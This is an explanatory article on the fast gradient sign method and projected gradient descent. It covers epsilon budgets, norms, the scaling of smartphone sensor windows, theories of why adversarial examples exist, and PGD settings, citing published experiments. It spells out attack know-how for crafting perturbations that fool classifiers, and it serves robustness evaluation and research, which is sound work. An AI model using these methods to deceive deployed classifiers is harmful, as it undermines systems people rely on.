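# Fast gradient sign and projected gradient attacks, and what their epsilon budgets mean for sensor data

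## Background: small input changes, epsilon budgets and sensor data

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are procedures for finding a small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. FGSM makes the change in one step, while PGD builds it up over many small steps. In both, no single input value may change by more than a set limit, epsilon. Researchers chose the usual values of epsilon for images, where every pixel has the same fixed range. They now run the same procedures on recordings from accelerometers, gyroscopes and other sensors, whose values have physical units and no common range, so a reader cannot judge from epsilon alone how large a change it permits.

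### Classifiers, losses and two kinds of gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, here a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. These outputs depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers.

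The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If the correct label is "walking", the loss is about 0.11 when the network assigns it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 when the probability is 0.1.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training keeps the inputs fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to move each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. FGSM and PGD instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y), which has one entry for each input value. If an entry is 2, raising that input value by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is −2, lowering the value by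 0.01 would have the same effect. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes both gradients. The slopes describe the loss only close to x, so predictions made from them get worse as the change gets larger.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gives a wrong output. If the original input is x and the change, called the perturbation, is δ, the adversarial example is x + δ. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, crafted perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard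 deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read but still left accuracy at 51%.

The general idea is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits a second group, led by Biggio, with independently finding the gradient-based method in 2013.

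The gap between crafted changes and random noise is a reason to run these attacks even where nobody expects an attacker. Adding random noise to a sensor model's inputs shows how it handles typical disturbances but reveals very little about the worst one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A deliberate search that finds no failure is better evidence of robustness, provided the search was good.

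### Three ways to measure a change

"Slightly" needs a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use, all of which belong to a family called Lp norms. Take an input of four numbers and the perturbation δ = (0.02, −0.04, 0, 0.04):

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Largest absolute change to any one value | max(0.02, 0.04, 0, 0.04) | 0.04 |
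| L2 | Straight-line distance between old and new input | √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0016) | 0.06 |
| L0 | Number of values that changed at all | 3 of 4 | 3 |

The choice of norm matters more as inputs get longer. If an attacker changes every value of a 1,152-number input by 0.04, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.04, but the L2 norm is 0.04 × √1152, or about 1.36, and the L0 norm is 1,152. An L-infinity limit therefore caps the change to each value but lets the attacker change all of them at once.

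None of the three distance metrics perfectly measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this for images and don't say which metric is best.

### The epsilon budget and the attacker

An epsilon budget, ε, is an upper limit on the size of the perturbation δ. From here on, size means the L-infinity norm unless another is named, so each entry of δ must lie between −ε and ε. The permitted inputs fill a box centred on x, with sides of length 2ε.

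For images, a few budgets have become standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, uses 8/255 for the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet. These are about 0.031 and 0.016 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, or eight and four steps of brightness on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Both values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the box. This matters because if a change is large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Carlini and colleagues warn that the suitable measure and ε may differ a good deal from task to task.

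The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about an attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. FGSM and PGD in their basic form are white-box attacks, which means the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Few real attackers know that much. NIST gives the main reason for assuming it anyway, which is to test a system against the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands an attacker with the same budget who can only send inputs and read the answers, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

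An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label, such as "laying" for a person who is walking. Every successful targeted example is also a successful untargeted one, so at a given budget the targeted attack is at least as hard.

Carlini and colleagues point out another assumption that often goes unstated: the attacker changes the model's input directly. For an image this means editing pixels, and for a phone it means altering the readings between the sensor and the model, which is different from shaking the phone. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) applies the same norms, kind of budget and division into targeted and untargeted attacks to body-worn sensors.

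Papers usually summarize a test by robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both without the attack and under a given attack at a given ε. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 windows correctly and the attack changes the answer on 300 of those. Robust accuracy is then 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. Some papers instead report the attack's success rate, often as a share of the inputs that the model first got right, which here is 300 out of 950, or about 32%. The two figures do not add up to 100% because they have different denominators.

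Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. An attack tries only some of the permitted perturbations and can miss one that works, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness.

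### A sensor window as a table of numbers

Engineers usually cut a sensor recording into sensor windows, which are fixed-length stretches of one or more channels, and the model labels each window separately. A window is a table with one row per channel and one column per time step.

The running example is a window from *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset often called UCI-HAR. According to its UCI Machine Learning Repository page, thirty volunteers wore a Samsung phone at the waist while they walked, went up and down stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The phone took 50 readings a second, and the dataset has 10,299 windows of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds, each.

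Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013), in *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, chose 2.56-second windows so that each would hold a full walking cycle of two steps, even for people who walk at half the usual pace. At the slow end of normal walking, 1.5 steps a second, half pace gives 1.92 steps per window, which is close enough. The window's 128 readings also suit the frequency analysis they used, which runs fastest when the number of readings is a power of two.

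| Channels | Unit | Numbers per window |
|---|---|---|
| Total acceleration, x, y and z | g (9.80665 m/s²) | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| Body acceleration, x, y and z | g | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| Angular velocity, x, y and z | radians per second | 3 × 128 = 384 |
| All nine | mixed | 1,152 |

FGSM and PGD treat this table as a list of 1,152 numbers and can change each one independently by up to ε, but the physical readings are related to one another. Total and body acceleration come from the same accelerometer. A filter estimates gravity as the part of the signal that varies more slowly than 0.3 times a second, and subtracting gravity from total acceleration gives body acceleration. An attack that changes the two sets of channels independently can therefore produce a window that the phone's processing could not. Neighbouring windows also overlap by half, so most readings appear in two windows, and an attack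 that changes each window separately may give the same reading two different values.

The dataset also comes in a second form, which has 561 summary features for each window, such as means, correlations and energies in frequency bands. The notes that accompany the files, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones Dataset* by Reyes-Ortiz, Anguita and colleagues, state that these features lie between −1 and 1, whereas the signals in the table above are in physical units. An ε of 0.05 on the features is therefore not comparable to an ε of 0.05 on the signals, so anyone reporting a result on "UCI-HAR" needs to state which form the attack changed.

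The dataset is old, and the 2025 survey *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* raises the concern that methods have become too closely fitted to it through years of reuse. It is still in use, though, and *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) uses the same nine channels.

### Min-max and z-score scaling

Networks train more easily when their inputs have similar sizes, so engineers usually rescale each channel first. Two formulas are common:

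- Min-max scaling: (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). The channel's lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
- Z-score scaling: (reading − mean) / standard deviation. The channel then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with no fixed ends.

An acceleration channel might run from −1.0 g to 1.5 g in the training data, with a mean of 0.1 g and a standard deviation of 0.4 g. A reading of 0.5 g becomes 0.6 under min-max scaling and 1.0 under z-score scaling. Because an attack normally works on the scaled numbers, the same ε permits a different change in g under each formula. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to single events. If one volunteer drops the phone and the maximum jumps from 1.5 g to 10 g, the readings that used to fill the scale from 0 to 1 now fall between 0 and about 0.23, while ε stays the same. Since the minimum and maximum normally come from the training data,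 a later reading can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Image researchers face a mild form of the same problem. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a 0-to-1 scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the smallest step as 0.007 because its network converted pixels to a different scale. Anyone who knows the conversion can undo it, since the original range is always the same. The attack library *Foolbox* (2017) accounts for the range by dividing every distance by the gap between the smallest and largest allowed values (0 and 255 in its example).

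A sensor channel has no obvious equivalent to the 0 to 255 range of an 8-bit image. The file format sets that range for every pixel, so 8/255 is the same size of change in any 8-bit image. The format also sets a smallest step, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes too small for the sensor or the file to record. Acceleration in g is bounded only by the instrument's limit, which varies with the device and its settings, and ordinary walking may never come near it. The lowest and highest values in a dataset depend on who wore the phone and what they did. A single window can also contain both acceleration and rotation rate, and the data don't establish how many radians per second are equivalent to 0.03 g. An analyst can scale ε by the instrument's range, the observed range or the standard deviation instead of 255, and each choice turns the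 same ε into a different physical budget.

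## The fast gradient sign method: one step derived from a linear model

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, they suspected that these arose because deep networks were too non-linear, with outputs that change sharply between one training example and the next. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. FGSM follows from that argument in a few lines of algebra.

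### The worst change to a linear score

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, b. The sign of the resulting score, w·x + b, decides the class. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose the score is positive and the attacker wants to push it below zero. Each term of the sum contains only one entry of δ, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. To reduce the score the most, the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by the full ε and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = −ε·sign(w), where "sign" is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. It lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the drop is εmn.

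Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5 and x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. With ε = 0.25, the attack works out as follows:

| Weight | Original value | Change | New value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0.2 | +0.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.15 | −0.125 |

The score falls by 0.875, from 0.7 to −0.175, and the class changes. The smallest budget that brings the score to zero is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2.

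There are eight ways to move all three inputs by 0.25 up or down, and only this one changes the class. The next best lowers the score by 0.625, which leaves it at 0.075. Random noise therefore usually fails even with three inputs, and it does far worse with more. For an image of 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.1 or −0.1 and an ε of 0.01, a perturbation can shift the score by at most 0.01 × 0.1 × 784, or 0.784. Random signs mostly cancel, so their typical shift is 0.01 × 0.1 × √784, or 0.028.

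Goodfellow and colleagues compare this build-up of tiny changes to "accidental steganography"; steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds to any pattern that lines up with its weights, even when other patterns in the image are much stronger.

### From a linear score to a network's loss

A deep network has no single list of weights that multiplies the input. Close to x, though, its loss is roughly a linear function of the change:

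L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y)·δ

The gradient now plays the part of w. The attacker wants the loss to go up, so each input moves in the direction of its own slope, and the result is the FGSM formula:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

One run of backpropagation gives the gradient, so the attack takes very little computation. Under the linear approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

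Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the sign comes from the choice of norm. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each input but not the number of inputs changed, so an input with a slope of 0.001 moves just as far as one with a slope of 2. Under an L2 limit, the best change is proportional to the gradient, so inputs with small slopes barely move. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) describe the same linear approximation in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, but the formula they print leaves out the sign. Copying it into code would produce a different attack, in which ε no longer caps the change to each value.

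For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation, because the loss depends on the input only through the score and always rises as the score falls. In the three-weight example, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.67 to 0.46, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.40 to 0.78. The linear approximation underestimates this rise, predicting only 0.29, but still identifies the worst perturbation. In a deep network, the slope of the loss with respect to an input can change sign between x and x + δ, so a full step of ε may overshoot or move some inputs the wrong way.

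### The experiments of 2014

The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same. Goodfellow and colleagues then attacked whole test sets, including MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

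| Data | Model | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, preprocessed | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Each hidden unit in a maxout network computes several linear functions and outputs the largest. In a separate test, a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

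The three values of ε in the paper that introduced FGSM are on different scales. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 images a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The panda's 0.007 applies to pixels after GoogLeNet's conversion. A reader therefore can't rank the attacks by ε, and comparing the CIFAR-10 value with today's 8/255 would be a mistake.

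The same paper also used FGSM for training. At every step, half of the loss came from the ordinary images and half from FGSM versions of them, recomputed as the weights changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained in this way averaged 0.782%. When the retrained network got an FGSM example wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

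As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on images with random noise added within the budget. When they randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel, the error on FGSM examples was 86.2%. When they drew the noise uniformly between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%, no better than with ordinary training. The effects of random noise at different pixels mostly cancel, as in the 784-pixel example, so most noisy images are hardly any harder than the originals and the network learns little from them.

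The drop to 17.9% calls for caution because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. FGSM examples built on the original network fooled the retrained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples built on the retrained network itself. An attacker who can see a model's own gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another model's. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) later cited this result as a hint that models trained this way may remain vulnerable to attacks built on other models.

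### Why 0.007, and why 0.25

Goodfellow and colleagues base their criterion for ε on recording precision. When the classes are well separated, a change too small for the sensor or file to record shouldn't alter the label. The panda example's ε of 0.007 is right at this limit, at a single brightness step. Papernot and colleagues note that some even smaller perturbations fool a model that accepts 32-bit numbers, but saving the image as an 8-bit file would erase them.

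That criterion can't justify the MNIST budget of 0.25, which is about 64 brightness steps on a 0-to-1 scale, a change any 8-bit file can record. A footnote in the paper instead justifies it by noting that the digits are essentially binary, with each pixel representing either ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore tolerate a change of a quarter of the range in either direction, and people can still read the digits. The paper doesn't explain its choice of 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

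Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, more than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most of a perturbation of up to 0.3. When they put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network with no adversarial training, an iterative version of FGSM caused at most 11.4% error. A budget of 0.25 or 0.3 is thus reasonable for MNIST because its pixels are unusually close to binary.

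An accelerometer reading of 0.4 g is a distinct measurement, not a distorted 0 or 1, so 0.25 being a standard FGSM budget doesn't justify using it for a sensor window. The precision criterion still applies, because every digital sensor has a smallest step. It would usually give a much smaller ε, expressed in a physical unit.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts (2018)*, a later overview of the field, states the rule behind the RobustBench budgets, that a change to the input must leave the true class unchanged. Unlike the precision criterion, this rule permits changes that a sensor would record and a person would notice. The overview also describes attacks within a norm limit as a "toy game" that is useful for basic research, because its rules are clear and defenders have found it very hard to win, but does not model real security problems.

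### Is linearity the cause?

The attack's success on so many models was part of the case for the linear explanation. Designers make common network parts behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so an attack that is derived from a linear model and needs little computation should work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted the logits of a maxout network. The logits changed in straight segments as ε varied, and the network misclassified the image over wide ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay in tiny pockets scattered through the input space, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, the wrong answers should have appeared and disappeared as ε changed.

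The linear view may also explain why one adversarial example often fools several models. Models that learn the same task may end up with similar weights, and so similar weak directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this idea by taking examples that had fooled a maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned point. When the softmax classifier also got an example wrong, it predicted the maxout network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The gap favours the linear view, although they accept that it doesn't explain every shared mistake.

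*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to flip the output of a typical two-layer network with random weights. For an input of d numbers whose length is √d, the output and the gradient are both about 1 in size, whatever d is. The gradient also hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of roughly fixed length therefore flips the output, and when d is 10,000, that step is about a hundredth of the length of the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with more layers. Both proofs cover untrained networks, and training can change both the slopes and the curvature.

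Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, challenged the basis of the argument. As n grows, εmn grows, but the clean score w·x can grow just as fast, in which case a larger n doesn't help the attacker. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

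Their second example is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. An ε of 0.25 shifts its score by about 0.25 × 5,000 = 1,250, but the clean image's score is about 2,500 from the boundary. The attacker needs an ε of 0.5 to reach the boundary, and that turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't name the class either.

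Both examples are sound, and they show that high dimension and linearity aren't enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker must shift the score by an amount that is large compared with the clean score. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that nearly repeat their neighbours, so the score and the shift grow together. When the contributions to the clean score partly cancel, the score grows more slowly than the shift, and the attacker gains. Longer sensor windows raise the same question of whether the shift grows faster than the clean score.

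Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate of growth for networks. Training normally starts with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps signals inside the network at a steady strength. Substituting 1/√n for m makes the shift grow as √n, so 100 times as many inputs make the network about 10 times as vulnerable rather than 100. In their experiments, this growth persisted after training but faded as they penalised large slopes more heavily. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers likewise had the strongest adversarial examples when the penalty on their weights was weakest.

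Tramèr and colleagues measured how linear a trained network is within the budget. If the loss were exactly linear there, FGSM would reach the highest possible loss in its single step. They attacked Inception v3, a large image classifier, with ε = 16/256 and a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. On average, the single step reached only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. The two perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. The loss was therefore far from linear, but the single step still made the model misclassify 69.6% of the images. On MNIST, plain FGSM reached between 17% and 49% of the iterative attack's loss on ordinary networks, and the highest figure came from a network that was close to linear.

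Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found more support for the linear model. In their experiments, the linear term dominated, and the average size of a network's gradients closely tracked its vulnerability. The size of ε may partly explain the disagreement, since a linear approximation gets worse as ε grows, and Tramèr's budget was about sixteen times the one in the panda example.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa (2018)* reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". Ordinary networks had a loss that curved strongly in some directions. Adversarial training made the loss flatter and more nearly linear, and the networks became more robust. If linearity itself did the harm, they should have become less robust. The formula εmn suggests an explanation. The damage depends on m as well as on n, so a network can be almost perfectly linear and still safe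 if its slopes are small. Linearity makes the worst direction easy to find, but a small step in that direction does more damage when the slopes are steep.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization (2026)*, a paper on altering data so that networks learn nothing useful from it, uses the drop in accuracy under FGSM to measure how linear a network is. Steeper slopes would also produce a bigger drop, so this measure can't distinguish them from greater linearity.

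Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin propose that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which the data barely vary, until it lies close to the data. Such a tilt reduces accuracy very little. In one of their calculations, where the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications. Sensor windows probably contain many such directions, since total and body acceleration nearly always move together, but Tanay and Griffin worked only with images.

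In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to small effects that add up inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features at once until their combined interference outweighs the feature that matters. In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they could only measure overlap indirectly and couldn't control it, so they could test the effect of robustness on overlap but not the reverse.

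Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from geometry instead of a linear model. They estimate that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of that class vary in about 10 to 20. Nearly every image is therefore close to images that the network confidently assigns to each of the other classes. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such dimensions had higher robust accuracy, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

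FGSM works whichever account is right, but the linear theory doesn't show how strong a failed attack is as evidence that a deep network is robust. For logistic regression, failure at a given ε proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. For a deep network, FGSM tries only one corner of the permitted box. A window of 1,152 numbers gives the box 2¹¹⁵² corners, and the worst input may not be at a corner. The linear approximation comes with no estimate of its error, so it can't be used to work out how much higher the loss rises elsewhere in the box. Salvatore and colleagues observe that the linear theory also doesn't easily explain why multi-step attacks such as PGD do better than FGSM.

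## Projected gradient descent: many small steps inside the budget

A full FGSM step can overshoot if the slope of the loss changes sign along the way. PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the slope after each one.

### Overshooting in one dimension

One input value is enough to show the problem. Let the margin be the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so that a negative margin is an error. Suppose that changing the input by δ gives

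margin(δ) = (δ − 0.4)² − 0.05

At δ = 0 the margin is 0.11 and the model classifies the input correctly. The slope of the margin there is −0.8, so raising the input slightly lowers the margin. In a two-class model the cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin falls, so an attack that increases the loss also raises the input. With ε = 1, FGSM moves in one step to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.31. The attack fails and the margin is larger than at the start, although every δ between about 0.176 and 0.624 gives a wrong answer.

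With the same budget and a step of 0.25, PGD succeeds at once. It starts here from the original input:

| Step | δ before | Slope of the margin | δ after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.25 | −0.0275 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.25 | −0.0275 |

From then on, δ alternates between 0.25 and 0.5 because every step has the same length, and it never reaches the lowest margin, −0.05 at δ = 0.4. The attack still succeeds because the model errs at both points. If the constant were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the model would err only between about 0.33 and 0.47, and the attack would step over that range forever, although a step of 0.1 would land on 0.4.

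FGSM succeeds on this input only if ε lies between about 0.176 and 0.624. An attacker with a budget of 1 can still choose δ = 0.4, so the input doesn't become safe again as ε grows. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget increases. If the accuracy measured under an attack rises with ε, the attack is missing perturbations that a smaller budget already allowed.

### The basic iterative method

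Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method as a direct extension of FGSM. It starts at the original image, takes a small signed step, clips the result so that no pixel has moved by more than ε, and repeats with a new gradient:

x⁰ = x, xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

They set the step size, α, to one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This rule was a heuristic, meant to let the image reach the edge of the box without requiring too much computation.

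"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared FGSM with the basic iterative method on Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budget, two brightness levels. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and fell to almost zero only as ε approached 128, by which point the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too. At budgets below 48, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, with finer changes that preserved the image's content. Raising the budget further did not make it more effective.

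The same three researchers published figures that suggest overshooting on real images, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They attacked an ordinary Inception v3 with steps towards the class that the model considered least likely, once with a single step and once with many:

| Attack on an ordinary Inception v3 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
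| One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy rises from 27.2% to 29.5% when the budget doubles from 8 to 16. Every change permitted at 8 is also permitted at 16, so the model can't be more robust at the larger budget. With many steps, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows.

### The PGD algorithm, line by line

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the signed steps and the clipping but started from a random point in the box. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes PGD in just these terms, as a random start followed by the basic iterative method, and credits the noisy start with making the attack stronger. For an input x with correct label y, the full procedure is:

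1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and set x⁰ = x + δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ, using the correct label y.
3. Add α to every value with a positive slope and subtract α from every value with a negative slope.
4. Clip to the epsilon box: if a value is now more than ε away from its original, move it back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip to the valid input range, for example 0 to 1 for a scaled image.
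6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Restart from line 1 with a new random δ as often as the computing budget permits, and count the attack as a success if any run produces a wrong answer.

FGSM is the special case with one step, α = ε and no random start.

"Projected" refers to the clipping. Projection moves a point outside a permitted region to the nearest point inside it, and for a box, clipping each value separately does this. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative, and is called "descent" by convention. Cevher (2024), in *Mathematics of Data*, objects to the name because a true projected gradient method would move each value in proportion to its slope, whereas practitioners repeat FGSM steps, which use only the signs of the slopes. Mądry and colleagues say they used signs because this makes the step size easier to choose.

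Line 5, which keeps each pixel in its valid range, is easy to forget. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* gives a PGD function for MNIST that clips δ to the epsilon box but never clips the image, so a black pixel at 0 can end up at −0.1. The rules of MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), a public contest to attack a robust digit classifier, require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues had combined the epsilon limit and the pixel range in one formula. With ε = 8, it lets a pixel at 250 move between 242 and 255, but not to 258. A z-scored sensor channel has no fixed minimum or maximum, so anyone attacking one has to choose limits for line 5 or leave it out.

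The random start also helps against networks trained on attacks that always begin at the original input x. According to the tutorial, such a network may develop a loss that is nearly flat at x and steep a short distance away. The first gradient of an attack that starts at x then provides almost no useful information.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

"PGD at ε = 8/255" is an incomplete description of an attack, because the step size α, the number of steps and the number of restarts also affect the result. In one run, each input value can move at most α times the number of steps. The box is 2ε wide, so if that limit is less than 2ε, a value that starts near one side may be unable to reach the other.

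In the one-dimensional example, a run that starts at δ = −1 with steps of 0.25 needs five steps to reach an error. After four steps it is at δ = 0, where the model is still right. Very long steps fail in another way. With α = 1 and a start at 0, the attack alternates between 1 and 0 without ever reaching an error.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths PGD takes, gives an example of current settings: 20 steps of size ε/4 from a random start, with three restarts when measuring robustness. The table lists these settings alongside the earlier attacks.

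| Use | ε | Step size α | Steps | Farthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test | 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, tests over a range of ε | varied | 0.025ε | 100 | 2.5ε |
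| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.25ε | 20 | 5ε |

The 40-step MNIST attack can move a pixel by at most 0.4 inside a box 0.6 wide. Kurakin and colleagues' attack starts at the centre of the box, so a total movement of 1.25ε per pixel is enough to reach any edge. In their tests over a range of budgets, Mądry and colleagues chose a total movement of 2.5ε so that each run could reach the boundary from any start and still move along it.

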